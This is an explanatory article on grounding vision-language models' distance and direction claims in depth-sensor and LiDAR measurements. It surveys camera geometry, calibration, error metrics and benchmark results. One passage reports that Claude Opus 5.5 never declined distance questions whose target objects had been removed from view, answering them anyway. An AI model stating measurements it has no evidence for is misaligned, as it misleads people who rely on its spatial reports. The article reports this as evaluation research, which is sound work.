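# Tying language-model statements about distance and position to sensor measurements in robots

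## What does it mean to tie a spatial statement to a measurement?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text and answers in text. Engineers increasingly build VLMs into embodied systems, which are robots, vehicles and wearable devices that sense a physical place and either act in it or advise a person who does. These systems have to describe how far away things are and in which direction. VLMs often get this wrong, and researchers increasingly try to correct the errors by connecting the model's words to values from sensors that measure distance. They usually call this grounding.

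Suppose someone asks a robot, "How far is the chair?" The robot can pass its camera picture to the VLM, which replies "about two metres" because chairs that look like this one in photographs tend to be about that far away. Or the robot can read the distance from a depth camera, get 3.0 m, and give that number to the VLM to put into a sentence. A listener cannot tell from the wording that only the second reply depends on where this chair actually stands.

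Gutierrez Maquilon, Hueber and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-Truth Depth in Vision Language Models*, built a VLM aid for emergency responders in two versions, with and without depth measurements. Their robot drove into an office that a mixed-reality headset filled with virtual smoke, and sixteen participants outside judged from video alone how far the robot was from a manikin playing the victim. The true distance was 3.22 m. Nine participants then got help from a VLM that received only the image, and their average estimate fell from 2.81 m to 2.56 m, further from the true distance. The other seven got help from the same VLM, but an object detector first labelled each object in the image with its distance as measured by the depth camera. Their average rose from 2.64 m to 2.97 m, and the standard deviation of their estimates fell from 0.94 m to 0.12 m. These results measure people's judgements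 after hearing the VLM, not the VLM's own error, and seven people judging one room are a weak basis for any general figure.

### Spatial claims and spatial hallucinations

A spatial claim is a statement about distance, size, direction, position or the relation between things in space. Four kinds are very common: absolute distance ("the chair is 3 m away"), order of distance ("the chair is nearer than the table"), direction ("the chair is on your left") and the relation between objects ("the chair is behind the table").

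Benchmarks test distance, direction and ordering separately. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced VSI-Bench in *Thinking in Space*. It has more than 5,000 questions about 288 indoor videos, with different tasks for absolute distance, relative distance and relative direction. *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (2026) separates ordering from distance with two tasks on objects marked with boxes in a pair of views. In one, the model ranks four objects by depth along the second camera's viewing axis. In the other, it gives each object's depth in metres along the axis of a named camera.

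A model can do well at judging order and direction but badly at estimating distances in metres, or the reverse. If it has the layout of a room right but takes everything to be half its true size, its orderings and directions are correct but every figure in metres is wrong. If it puts the chair at 3.1 m and the table at 2.9 m when the true values are the other way round, each estimate is off by only 20 cm, but the order is wrong.

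A spatial hallucination is a spatial claim, stated as fact, that the scene's geometry contradicts. Published definitions vary. *3D-VCD* (2026), which deals with embodied agents, counts any response that contradicts the true scene, including a claim that an absent object is present. *Geo3R* (2026) uses "spatial reasoning hallucination" for errors caused by a model's poor grasp of three-dimensional structure, rather than by a mismatch between the picture and the words. The broader definition is useful for robots with sensors because it does not specify a cause, so it covers false statements that come from faulty readings as well as from bad guesses.

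For numbers, the definition also needs a tolerance. "3 m" should not count as a hallucination for a chair at 3.02 m. The acceptable error depends on the task, and closing a gripper on a cup requires a far tighter limit than directing a person to the door.

### Why one image does not fix the scale

A simple camera model relates an object's height in the image to its real height:

h = fH / Z

An object's height in an image is h = fH/Z, where h is in pixels, f is the camera's focal length (also in pixels), H is the object's real height and Z is its depth, the distance along the camera's viewing axis. For a camera with f = 552 pixels, a chair 1.0 m tall at a depth of 3 m spans 552 × 1.0 / 3 = 184 pixels. A child's chair 0.5 m tall at 1.5 m spans 552 × 0.5 / 1.5, which is also 184 pixels. The height in the image therefore determines the ratio of real height to depth, but not either value alone.

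The same holds for whole scenes. If everything in a room were twice as large and twice as far from the lens, the photograph would be the same. The review *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) calls estimating depth from one image ill-posed because scenes of different sizes can produce identical pictures. Moving the camera does not help by itself. As *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* (2026) notes, a video from a single camera fits a world of any size, provided the camera's movement is scaled by the same factor.

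An unknown focal length adds another ambiguity. *Zoom In, Scale Out* (Noor and Arifin, 2026) isolated it with digital zoom, which means cropping a photo and enlarging the crop to full size. Nothing in the scene moves, so a correct depth model should return the same distances. The estimates from Depth Anything V2, a widely used network that estimates depth from single images, instead changed almost exactly as if the camera had moved closer. In one street scene, a threefold zoom cut its median depth for the same points from 28.5 m to 7.8 m, while LiDAR measured 21.3 m. Another network, Depth Pro, produced nearly constant depths under zoom when given the true focal length. Knowing the focal length doesn't help tell the two chairs apart, though, since the same camera took both pictures.

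Familiar size usually makes a guess workable. The formula can be rearranged as Z = fH / h, so anyone who knows a chair's height can work out its distance. People do this too; Yang and colleagues give the example of using a drinks can, about 12 cm tall, as a yardstick for the things around it. The estimate is only as good as the assumed size. *SpaceVista* (2025) reports that models typically take chairs to be 50 to 70 cm tall. For the 1.0 m chair at 3 m, those heights give a distance between 1.5 m and 2.1 m, even with flawless arithmetic.

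There is direct evidence that VLMs rely on such assumptions. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) altered parts of the image and tracked how the models' size estimates changed. It concludes that an estimate in centimetres is best understood as a typical value for the category, adjusted in response to the image in ways that differ from model to model. Apparent size can also mislead models about which object is farther away. In the synthetic scenes of *Why Far Looks Up* (2026), models that used size as a depth cue did worse as the farther object grew larger than the nearer one.

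Familiar object sizes can still help set the scale of a scene that contains several such objects. *UniMetric* (2026) combines rough size ranges for these objects into one scale for the whole scene, so that errors in the individual guesses can partly offset each other. The method needs objects whose heights it can measure in the reconstructed scene, and a single scale factor cannot correct a reconstruction whose shape is wrong.

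### How sensors obtain distance

Ranging sensors get around the ambiguity by bringing in a physical quantity that a single picture lacks. For a stereo camera, that quantity is the gap between two lenses, called the baseline. The device finds the same surface point in both images and measures how far it has shifted from one to the other, the disparity d. With a baseline B, the depth is

Z = fB / d

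For f = 552 pixels and a baseline of 5 cm, the chair at 3 m shifts by 9.2 pixels and the child's chair at 1.5 m by 18.4. This difference makes it easy to tell apart two chairs that looked the same height through one lens. Structured-light cameras also use triangulation, but with a projector in place of one lens. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes how such a device casts a known infrared pattern on the scene and computes depth from the way surfaces deform it.

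LiDAR measures distance by sending out a laser pulse and timing the echo. If the round-trip delay is Δt and the speed of light is c, the distance is r = cΔt / 2. An echo from 3 m away takes about 20 nanoseconds. Time-of-flight cameras apply a related principle at many pixels at once, often by measuring the phase shift of a returning modulated infrared signal. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that the product name "depth camera" does not reveal the method, since some depth cameras triangulate and others time light.

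The two formulas also give different distances. Stereo gives depth, the distance along the viewing axis, while a LiDAR pulse gives range, the straight-line distance from the sensor. For a chair 3 m ahead and 1 m to the side, at sensor height, the depth is 3.0 m and the range is about 3.16 m. Papers do not always distinguish the two terms. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, for example, defines depth as distance along the ray through each pixel, which is range. A system that compares a LiDAR value with a depth map needs to convert one of them first.

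### Measured depth and estimated depth

Depth from any of these devices is measured depth. Estimated depth is what a neural network infers from ordinary images after training on many pictures with known distances. Both can be stored as a depth map, a picture in which every pixel holds a distance, and later software can treat the two identically. But measured distances are calculated from a known baseline or the travel time of light, while estimated distances depend on regularities in the training data, so the ambiguity of the two chairs remains even when the estimate looks plausible.

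Researchers call estimated depth "relative" if it is correct only up to an unknown scale and "metric" if it is in real units such as metres. "Metric" describes only the unit, so it is easy to mistake a metric estimate for a measurement.

In *What the Averages Hide*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how often such metric estimates fail. They ran 11 recent networks on 4,406 images of everyday scenes. They tested seven of the networks both with and without the true focal length and the other four only with it, for 18 evaluations in all. They counted an image as a failure if fewer than half of its pixels had estimated depths within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. The best evaluation failed on 7.7% of images and the worst on 44.0%. In 78.8% of failures, the network had the shape of the scene right and only its scale wrong. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a blank wall, which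 can look the same in a photograph taken from 1 m as from 5 m.

Their results also suggest that a little measurement could correct many of these failures. When they multiplied each failed depth map by the best single correction factor, 98.3% of the failures disappeared. They computed that factor from the true depth of every pixel, so a practical system would do less well, but in principle one known length in the scene is enough to set the scale.

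Some systems are near the boundary between measurement and estimation. In *StereoVLM*, Xu (2026) trained a VLM on pairs of images from calibrated stereo cameras. A neural network matches the two views, which is a kind of estimation, while the known geometry of the cameras provides the scale. This is much closer to measurement than using a network on a single image, though an error in matching still causes an error in the distance.

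### Calibration and reference frames

A sensor reading is of little use until the system knows where the sensor is and how its readings map to the space around it. For a camera, calibration provides this information. The intrinsics are the lens parameters, chiefly the focal length and the pixel at the optical centre, and they convert a position in the image into a direction in space. With a focal length of 552 pixels, a point 184 pixels to the right of centre at a depth of 3 m lies 184 × 3 / 552 = 1.0 m to the right of the viewing axis. The extrinsics are a sensor's position and orientation relative to something else, such as a second sensor or the robot's body. A stereo camera needs both intrinsics and extrinsics for each of its lenses, as the review *3D Human Pose and Shape Estimation from LiDAR Point Clouds* (2025) notes, and a robot needs both to project LiDAR points onto the camera image.

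A reference frame is the origin and axes from which a system gives positions and directions. Robots that use the ROS software usually follow Open Robotics' *REP 0103*, which sets x as forward, y as left and z as up from the robot's body, in metres. In that frame, a chair 3 m ahead and 1 m to the right has x = 3 and y = −1. If the robot turns 90 degrees to its right on the spot, the chair is then 1 m ahead and 3 m to the left. The statement "the chair is on the right" is now false, even though the chair has not moved and its distance from the robot is unchanged.

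A distance also needs an origin. "Three metres away" can be measured from the camera, the robot's front edge or the person wearing the headset, and on a large machine the difference matters. Yang and colleagues distinguish an egocentric view, centred on the observer, from an allocentric one, centred on the surroundings, and trace some VLM errors to confusion between them. A depth sensor would not have prevented one of the errors they describe, in which the route in the question called for a left turn but Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "right" because the camera had panned right.

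### Two ways of scoring a distance

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the error, in metres. Answers that are off by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3 m have an MAE of 0.3 m, whether they are too high or too low. MAE is easy to confuse with the error of the average answer. In the smoke-filled office, the seven participants who later got depth readings first estimated the distance to a window handle from video alone. Their mean estimate was 4.56 m, only 0.11 m more than the true distance of 4.45 m. But the estimates had a standard deviation of 2.29 m. Large overestimates and underestimates had cancelled out, so the MAE would have been far larger than 0.11 m.

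Mean relative accuracy (MRA), which Yang and colleagues introduced with VSI-Bench, judges each error against the true value. It sets ten limits, from 50% down to 5% in steps of five points, and the score is the share of limits that the answer's relative error stays below. For a true distance y and an answer ŷ,

MRA = (1/10) Σ 1[ |ŷ − y| / y < 1 − θ ], with θ = 0.50, 0.55, …, 0.95

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. Say the true distance is 4.0 m and the model answers 3.5 m. The relative error is 0.5 / 4.0 = 12.5%. That is below eight of the limits, from 50% down to 15%, and above the last two, 10% and 5%. The score is 0.8. A benchmark then averages the scores over all its questions, so an overall MRA of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of the answers were correct.

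A half-metre error scores 0.9 on MRA when the true distance is 8 m and zero when it is 1 m, but it adds the same amount to MAE in both cases. MRA also gives zero for any error of 50% or more, so answers of 6 m and 60 m score the same for an object 4 m away. Neither measure distinguishes overestimates from underestimates. If a wall is 4.0 m away, estimates of 4.5 m and 3.5 m score the same, although a robot that overestimates the distance is more likely to hit the wall.

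### Where a measurement can enter

Designers can bring a measured distance into a VLM's answer at four places. The simplest is beside the object's name. Gutierrez Maquilon and colleagues printed the depth camera's reading in the label of each detected object, so the VLM only had to repeat it. The VLM can also call a tool, another program that returns a distance, and use the result in its reply. *Seeing Is Not Measuring* (2026) takes this approach to questions about distance and size.

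A third place to tie a statement to a measurement is inside the model. *Retrieve-to-Localize* (Park, Moon and colleagues, 2026) aligns features of LiDAR points with a language model and computes an object's coordinates from the points around it, instead of having the model write the coordinates as text.

The last is a check of the finished answer. *RelCheck* (2026), for example, takes an image and a model's response, gathers evidence about the objects and their relations, and has a language model correct the response to fit that evidence. All of the evidence comes from the image, including the geometry, which RelCheck takes from two-dimensional boxes around the objects. To check a claim in metres, such a system would also need a reading from a ranging sensor.

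## How often do vision-language models misstate distances and directions?

Published error rates for spatial claims vary widely, even between closely related models. In one benchmark from November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol got 3% of questions about direction wrong. In another from the same month, the related GPT-6 Astra got 73% of questions about distance wrong. The rate depends on the kind of claim, what the model receives besides images, and how large an error the scoring allows, so an error rate from one test is a poor guide to the rate on another.

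### Distances in scanned rooms

The 3% figure comes from ActSpace-Bench, a benchmark that Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Seeking in Space*. They built it from photographs and 3D scans of 72 indoor scenes and tested 23 VLMs on its 994 questions. A model begins with one photograph of a room and three to five questions about objects that are mostly out of view. To find them, it moves through the room in steps of about 0.3 m and turns of about 45 degrees, and after each move it receives a real photograph from roughly its new position. It can make at most 40 moves and keeps only the first photograph and the eight latest. It also receives a running record of how far it has moved and turned, which the software calculates from the true camera positions.

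Some questions require the distance in metres between the centres of two objects, which are 0.5 m to 8 m apart. Others concern which object is nearest to a given one, where an object lies relative to the starting view, or where it would lie for someone standing at one object and facing another. The rest combine direction and distance, such as which object on the left is nearest. The table gives MRA as a percentage for distances in metres and the percentage of correct answers for all other questions.

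| | Distance in metres (MRA) | Order of distance | Direction from the start | Direction from an imagined viewpoint | Direction and distance combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65.0 | 98.1 | 78.9 | 88.9 | 91.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.0 | 87.5 | 77.5 | 72.0 | 84.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52.6 | 76.8 | 77.0 | 71.3 | 64.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 37.7 | 55.6 | 57.5 | 30.1 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30.9 | 56.1 | 44.6 | 26.2 | 36.7 |
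| SenseNova-SI-1.1-2B | 29.3 | 43.2 | 22.1 | 22.6 | 38.0 |
| Random guessing | 17.0 | 37.1 | 21.7 | 25.0 | 31.3 |

The Claude models come from Anthropic. Qwen3.6-27B is a general model from Alibaba that anyone can download, and SenseNova-SI is a small model with special training on spatial data. The people in the top row were expert annotators who answered 196 of the questions. They were given the photographs that show the objects, so they did not have to explore. Even so, they scored only 65.0 on distances in metres, so this task is hard for people too.

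Claude Opus 5.5's score of 54.0 understates how well it judges distances. About one in seven distance questions can't be answered, because Liu and colleagues removed every photograph of one of the objects to see whether models would decline. Opus never declined, so it scored zero on these questions. Its average on the rest works out to about 63.

Liu and colleagues also tested the models without exploration, giving them the photographs along the shortest route that shows every object in the questions. On this "oracle route", the share of distances within 25% of the truth rose from about 70% to 84% for Opus and 89% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Their direction errors fell to 4% and 3%, respectively. Opus was still off by more than 25% on about one distance in six, which means an error of more than 1 m on a distance of 4 m.

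The oracle route gave these two models camera positions along with the photographs, and so the distance the camera had moved between shots. In principle, that distance fixes the scale of the room, as the baseline of a stereo camera does. When the models received only the necessary photographs, out of order and without positions, their overall scores fell from 85.6% to 75.2% for Opus and from 89.7% to 83.1% for Sol. A robot that tracks its own movement can supply camera positions, but someone who uploads a few photographs usually can't.

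The models also tended to underestimate distances. For 20 of the 23 models, the median answer was below the true distance. Even on the oracle route, the median answers from Opus and Sol were about 95% of the true distance, or 2.85 m for a gap of 3 m. A robot that relied on these answers would tend to judge the space between two objects as narrower than it is.

Models make larger errors about an object's position once they no longer have the photograph it appeared in. At the end of each run, Liu and colleagues asked two of the models for the position of every object in the questions. GPT-6.1 Terra's median error was 0.42 m for objects in photographs it still had. For objects it had seen earlier but whose photographs it no longer had, it gave a position in only 15% of cases, with a median error of 1.42 m. Claude Haiku 5.5's median error rose from 0.50 m to 2.06 m. On a long patrol, a robot's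 model could therefore be badly wrong about where things are in a room it left a minute ago, even if it is fairly accurate about the room it is in.

### Why another benchmark gives much worse figures

*Ropedia Xperience 2* (Ropedia Research Team, 2026) tested 12 models on 500 questions about 20 places, 15 indoors and five outdoors, scanned with a handheld LiDAR device. No model answered more than 34% of the distance questions correctly, and GPT-6 Astra answered 27% correctly (23 of 84). But every model scored at least 74% on questions about height and relative position, where GPT-6 Astra scored 98% and 93% respectively.

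Much of the difference from ActSpace-Bench comes from the scoring. The Ropedia team counted a numerical distance as correct only if it was within 10% or 0.1 m of the true value, whichever is larger. An answer of 3.5 m for a true distance of 4.0 m earns 0.8 on MRA but counts as wrong under the Ropedia rule.

Tightening the tolerance from 25% to 10% could cut a model's score almost in half. If a model's errors follow a bell curve centred on a 5% underestimate, with a standard deviation of 15%, about 89% of its answers are within 25% of the truth. That is about the same share as for GPT-6.1 Sol on the oracle route. Only about 47% of the answers are within 10%.

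The remaining gap has several possible causes. ActSpace-Bench supplied camera positions, while *Ropedia Xperience 2* does not mention supplying them. A quarter of the Ropedia scenes are outdoors, while ActSpace-Bench has only rooms. Scores can also vary between sets of indoor scenes. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 70.6% overall on the ActSpace-Bench rooms from one collection of scans and 76.7% on those from another.

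Ten of the 12 models in the Ropedia test date from 2024 or 2025, so the 34% ceiling mostly reflects older models. Age doesn't explain everything, though, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, had the best distance score. It got 28 of the 84 questions right, five more than GPT-6 Astra, which is too small a difference to rank them.

The high scores on height and relative position are partly due to the form of the answers. Only 84 of the 500 questions require a number, and most of the others take a short answer in words. A guess about which of two objects is higher is right half the time, whereas a guessed distance in metres is rarely within 10% of the true value. Some questions answered in words are still hard, though, and no model got more than 55% right on those about translation, meaning a shift in position.

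### Comparing distances and measuring them

Testing the same models on both tasks with the same pictures is a fairer way to separate comparing distances from measuring them. Li and Yu (2026), in *From Hallucination to Grounding*, did this with CRISP, a benchmark of 9,839 questions about 1,162 single photographs, half taken indoors and half from cars. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B got 87.8% of the multiple-choice questions about distance right, such as which of two objects is closer to the camera, but scored 47.7 on questions that require a distance in metres. The gap was smaller for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which scored 74.9% on multiple choice and 51.8 on distances in metres.

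The 40-point fall for Qwen3-VL-32B is between two different measures, because the scores in metres are MRA. Guessing would score 50% on a choice between two objects, while 47.7 in MRA is slightly less than a model would score if every answer were off by 27%.

Both tests also made the comparisons easier by excluding objects at similar distances. Li and Yu used only pairs whose distances differed by more than 1 m. In ActSpace-Bench, the nearest and second-nearest objects had to differ by at least 0.3 m and 15%. Neither test measures how well a model can tell that a table at 2.9 m is closer than a chair at 3.1 m.

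Robots most often need the distance from their own camera to an object, and CRISP tests this too. Li and Yu had each model list the marked objects in a photograph with their sizes and distances. GPT-5.2 did best on distance from the camera, with an average error of about 36%, counting any error above 100% as 100%. Among proprietary models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at comparing distances (85.1%) but had the largest average error in stating distance from the camera, about 56%. A model's accuracy at judging which object is nearer is therefore no evidence that its estimates in metres are accurate.

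The main CRISP results are best read as a measure of quick answers from a single photograph. Li and Yu withheld the lens parameters to test whether models could rely on the familiar sizes of objects instead. They also switched off or limited the extended reasoning that many models carry out before answering. When they allowed more reasoning on a sample of 100 scenes, the overall score rose from 55.3 to 59.9 for GPT-5 Mini and from 59.4 to 61.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

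More recent models show the same weakness in moving scenes. *From Sight to Foresight* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SpatialMind-Benchmark, a set of 2,000 questions about where things are, how they have moved and where they will be next, based on driving videos and footage from wearable cameras. GPT-6 Astra answered 73.8% of the multiple-choice questions about relative motion correctly. Its MRA on the current distance between things was only 14.0, the score a model would get if its answers were typically off by 40% to 50%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest of the four proprietary models on these distances, with 23.1.

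In these results, GPT-6 Astra scored 29.1 on distances in the part of the video it had not yet received, twice its score on distances in the part it had. Predicting a distance can hardly be easier than judging a visible one, so the two sets of questions presumably differ in some other way, such as the objects or the range of distances. This is a reason not to compare the scores too closely.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on about 30,000 similar questions, which raised its MRA on current distances from 13.3 to 57.3. Given such a large gain, the model probably had enough visual information before training. But the same software produced the answers for training and testing, so part of the gain may come from learning that software's conventions.

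The distances this benchmark treats as correct are partly estimates. Wang and colleagues had a neural network estimate the depth of every pixel, then scaled and shifted the result to fit a sparse set of sensor readings. This sets the overall scale, but where the network gets the shape of an object wrong, the distances are wrong too. Some of each model's measured error may therefore come from errors in these reference distances, though this is unlikely to be most of it when the models are this far off.

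### Directions and points of view

An error rate for direction depends on how finely the test divides the space. ActSpace-Bench uses four quadrants (front-left, front-right, back-left and back-right), and every correct direction is at least 20 degrees from the nearest boundary. The error rates of 3% and 4% on the oracle route therefore mean that the models nearly always picked the right quadrant. Each quadrant covers 90 degrees, so even a correct answer is too imprecise for a robot to turn and face the object.

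Weak models do no better than chance on these questions. Liu and colleagues found that InternVL3.5, several other small general models and all the spatially specialised models got 69% to 79% of directions wrong, while random guessing would get 75% wrong. Giving these models the right photographs made no difference to their accuracy.

When more capable models get a direction wrong, they usually still get one half of it right. On the oracle route, 91% of the direction errors by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 83% of those by Claude Sonnet 5.5 had front and back correct but left and right swapped, or the reverse. GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, had to say where a cutting board was relative to its starting view. The board was behind it and to the right, but the camera had since turned almost all the way round, so the board appeared on the left of the latest photograph, and Terra answered "back-left". It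 had located the board but mixed two reference frames, even though its record of movements included how far it had turned.

Models have more trouble with directions when they must imagine the viewpoint. In CRISP, Qwen3-VL-32B got 72.7% of directions right from the camera's viewpoint, but only 35.7% when it had to imagine standing at one object and facing another. ActSpace-Bench asks such questions in pairs, with the second swapping the two objects' roles, so the correct answers mirror each other. When the proprietary models explored on their own, their answers failed to mirror each other in 10% to 37% of these pairs. They rarely contradicted themselves about distance, making comparisons that conflicted with their own figures in at most 2.9% of cases.

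*SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) makes direction harder to judge by dividing it into eight horizontal sectors plus above and below, and by asking models to imagine changes to a scene, such as moving an object or rotating the whole layout. About two thirds of its 3,862 questions involve such a change. The questions also cover distance, visibility and which objects would move together. The best of 21 models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 58.0% overall, while people scored 87.2%. Even in unaltered scenes, Gemini 3.5 Flash got only 62.9% of directions from the camera right.

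Accuracy on directions also depends on the reference frame, more for some models than for others. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B got 38.5% of directions right when they were relative to the camera and 24.0% when they were relative to an object. The stronger Qwen3.7-Plus got 53.9% and 48.3%. When a robot tells a person facing it that something is "on your left", it is giving the harder kind of direction, because "left" is relative to the person and not to the robot's camera.

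### Which models do better

Training on spatial data has not reliably helped. In SpaceCast-Bench, the six spatially specialised models scored between 25.7% and 29.1%, compared with 25.9% for random guessing. In ActSpace-Bench, no specialised model scored more than one point higher with the oracle route than with no pictures. Size may be part of the reason, since the specialised models in ActSpace-Bench have at most eight billion parameters, but general models that are not much larger did use the pictures.

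Training can still work when it resembles the task, as Wang and colleagues found for distance. Li and colleagues raised the score of Qwen3-VL-4B on SpaceCast-Bench from 34.0% to 65.7% by training it on questions from their own software. The model's average score on six other benchmarks also rose, so it had learned something more general than the format of one test. The label "spatial model" is a weak guide by itself, and it matters more whether the training covered the kind of claim the robot will make.

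The strongest general models are now close to people on some tasks. In ActSpace-Bench, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 83.1% and human annotators scored 82.5% on the same questions, using the same photographs and no camera positions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has matched the human score on Blueprint-Bench 2, a test of drawing floor plans of homes from photographs.

The larger gaps between models and people mostly come from tests of weaker or older models. The 29-point gap in SpaceCast-Bench, for example, is between people and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the test included neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor any GPT-6 model. The gap may be narrower now, but GPT-6 Astra's results on the Ropedia questions and SpatialMind-Benchmark suggest that models still misstate distances in metres despite their progress on layout.

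### Faults in the tests

Some of the errors that benchmarks record come from flawed questions. VSI-Bench, the video benchmark that Yang and colleagues introduced, contained questions about objects that do not appear in the frames a model receives, and a model can only guess the distance to an object it has not been shown. Researchers therefore corrected the benchmark and released the new version as ReVSI-Bench, which has since also been used to test models that call measuring tools. Scores on the original VSI-Bench mix errors of judgement with errors on questions that had no visible answer, and older comparisons between models have the same problem.

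ActSpace-Bench checks whether each object is visible in each photograph. Its software projects points from the object's surface into the image and compares them with both the 3D scan and the depth sensor's readings. An object counts as visible only if enough of it is unobstructed and it fills enough of the picture. Each question meant to have an answer concerns objects that pass this check in at least one photograph.

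Some questions have the opposite fault, in that a model can answer them without looking at the pictures. One ActSpace-Bench question is about the distance between a washing machine and an oven in a kitchen. The answer is 1.1 m, and anyone who knows that kitchen appliances tend to stand close together could guess about a metre. Liu and colleagues tried to remove such clues by training a simple text classifier to guess the answers and discarding the questions on which it did best. Even so, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 44.1% with no pictures, compared with 28.0% for random guessing.

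Li and Yu went further and replaced the names of objects with numbers, so that the words "washing machine" never appear in the question. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 54.0 with the photograph and 32.8 without it, compared with 25.9 for random guessing. It still beat random guessing without the photograph because a model can still guess a typical distance for a typical photograph. A score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the same model's score without the photograph. The specialised models in ActSpace-Bench gained almost nothing from the pictures, so a result in the thirties doesn't measure their ability to perceive a room.

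In 2025, TableTest showed that models were also sensitive to how a spatial question was phrased, so a test that used only one phrasing could overstate or understate a model's ability. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by writing 12 versions of each type of question and drawing from them at random.

The form of the answer can matter as much as the phrasing. CRISP checks whether a model's direct answers agree with the distances it gives when it lists the objects in the same photograph. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers agreed 82.9% of the time on comparisons, but its distances in metres agreed only to an MRA of 28.6, about as well as numbers that differ by 35% to 40%. Some of these mismatches occurred because the list lacked the necessary entry. In the rest, the model gave two different distances for the same thing, so at least one must be wrong. A benchmark that asked only once would have recorded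 only one of the two distances.

Tests of whole tasks can miss spatial errors, a problem that MetaSpace addresses. A robot can reach a chair without ever having a correct figure for the distance, by steering towards the chair and stopping when it fills the camera's view. *Ropedia Xperience 2* cites results in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 92% of trials on a test of following route instructions and 82% on a test of searching for objects. It answered 27% of the Ropedia distance questions correctly. During navigation, a robot can correct a bad estimate on the way because each step brings a new picture. A person who hears "the step down is two metres ahead" may have no chance to correct a wrong distance before reaching the step.

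## Why do models give wrong distances even when the image holds useful evidence?

A single photograph can't determine the scale of a scene, but it contains evidence about which object is nearer and how the room is laid out. VLMs often get these wrong too. The model may lack the geometric information, either because it never extracts it from the picture or because it loses it in later processing. It may also have the information but not use it in its answer. Or it may answer with typical values learned in training, such as 2 m for the gap between a sofa and a television.

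These explanations predict different experimental results. If a model answers from typical values, its answers should change little when the picture changes. If it lacks the information, researchers should not find it in the model's internal states. If it has the information but doesn't use it, researchers should find it there even when the answer is wrong, and strengthening that information inside the model should correct the answer. Experiments of all these kinds suggest that each explanation is right for some models and some kinds of claim.

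### Steady answers that are wrong

Bhat and Yamasaki (2026), in *Consistent Yet Wrong*, looked for typical values with a benchmark called ViewDiag. Models estimate the distance in metres between two marked regions of a picture, then do the same with pictures of those regions from other viewpoints. The 1,308 questions cover 176 pairs of regions in 80 scenes, with two to ten views of each pair. Of the questions, 941 use computer-generated interiors, 72 real rooms and 295 street scenes recorded from a car.

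The distance between two regions stays the same when the camera moves, so a model that measured it correctly would give the same answer from every viewpoint. A model that always output "2 m" regardless of the image would be just as consistent. If a robot queries its VLM from three positions and gets "2 m" each time, that agreement is therefore only weak evidence that the answer is right.

To detect this kind of steadiness, Bhat and Yamasaki measured how concentrated each model's answers were over the whole benchmark. "Top-1 mass" is the share of answers taken up by the most common one. "Effective support" is roughly the number of different answers the model uses:

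effective support = 1 / Σ p(y)²

where p(y) is the share of answers equal to y. A model that gives four answers equally often has an effective support of 1 / (4 × 0.25²) = 4. If it gives one of them 70% of the time and the others 10% each, the figure drops to about 1.9.

| | MAE | Most common answer (top-1 mass) | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZoeDepth | 4.59 m | 1% | 450 |
| DepthLM | 5.77 m | 4% | 147 |
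| InternVL3-8B | 6.22 m | 19% | 12 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 6.40 m | 30% | 7.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6.42 m | 40% | 7.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 7.79 m | 56% | 3.2 |

ZoeDepth is a network that estimates depth from a single image, and a program calculated the distances from its depth maps. Its 4.59 m error therefore reflects estimated depth, not sensor measurements. DepthLM is a VLM adapted to predict depth, SpatialRGPT is a VLM with special spatial training, and the other four are general VLMs. SpatialRGPT had an MAE of 7.54 m, worse than three of the general models.

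LLaVA gave the same figure for more than half of the questions, which is strong evidence that it was giving a typical value. Smaller differences in how concentrated the answers are are harder to interpret, because VLMs tend to write round numbers while ZoeDepth's output has decimals. A wide spread of answers doesn't show that they are accurate. ZoeDepth had an effective support of 450, but a model that gave each of the 176 pairs one fixed distance could have at most 176, so ZoeDepth must have changed its answers for some pairs between viewpoints.

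The overall errors are also a poor guide to accuracy for indoor robots, because they mostly reflect the street scenes. Qwen2-VL-7B had an average error of 16.57 m in the street scenes and 1.03 m in the real rooms. ZoeDepth's overall lead comes entirely from the street scenes, where its error was 8.10 m. Indoors, the published figures imply an average error of about 3.6 m for ZoeDepth and 3.5 m for Qwen2-VL-7B.

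For most of these models, a wrong scale alone does not explain the errors. Multiplying all of a model's answers by the single factor that best fits the true distances cut SpatialRGPT's error only to 7.21 m and raised InternVL3-8B's to 6.51 m. The error can rise because the factor minimises squared errors, not absolute ones. Only the small VILA1.5-3B improved greatly, from 15.14 m to 6.84 m.

Bhat and Yamasaki also compared the models' internal states for 512 pairs of views that had produced the same answer. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the states differed in every pair, which they interpret as a failure to update the answer when the evidence changed. But differing states aren't a fault by themselves, since a perfectly accurate model's states could also change with the viewpoint while its answer stayed the same. In SpatialRGPT, the states were nearly identical, which suggests that the change of viewpoint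 barely affected the part of the model they examined.

All of these VLMs are small or old. InternVL3-8B has eight billion parameters, and Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.6 date from 2024. ViewDiag shows that steady answers can be badly wrong, but not how often this happens with current frontier models.

### What the picture adds to a typical value

Removing the picture is a more direct test. ChatGPT 5.5 received only the text of the object-size questions in *Ill-Posed by Design*, such as "How tall is this microwave?", and its answers came within 10% of the tape-measured size 36.9% of the time. None of the 12 open models did better than 30.8% on these everyday scenes, even with the photographs. One person who looked at the photographs scored 39.3%.

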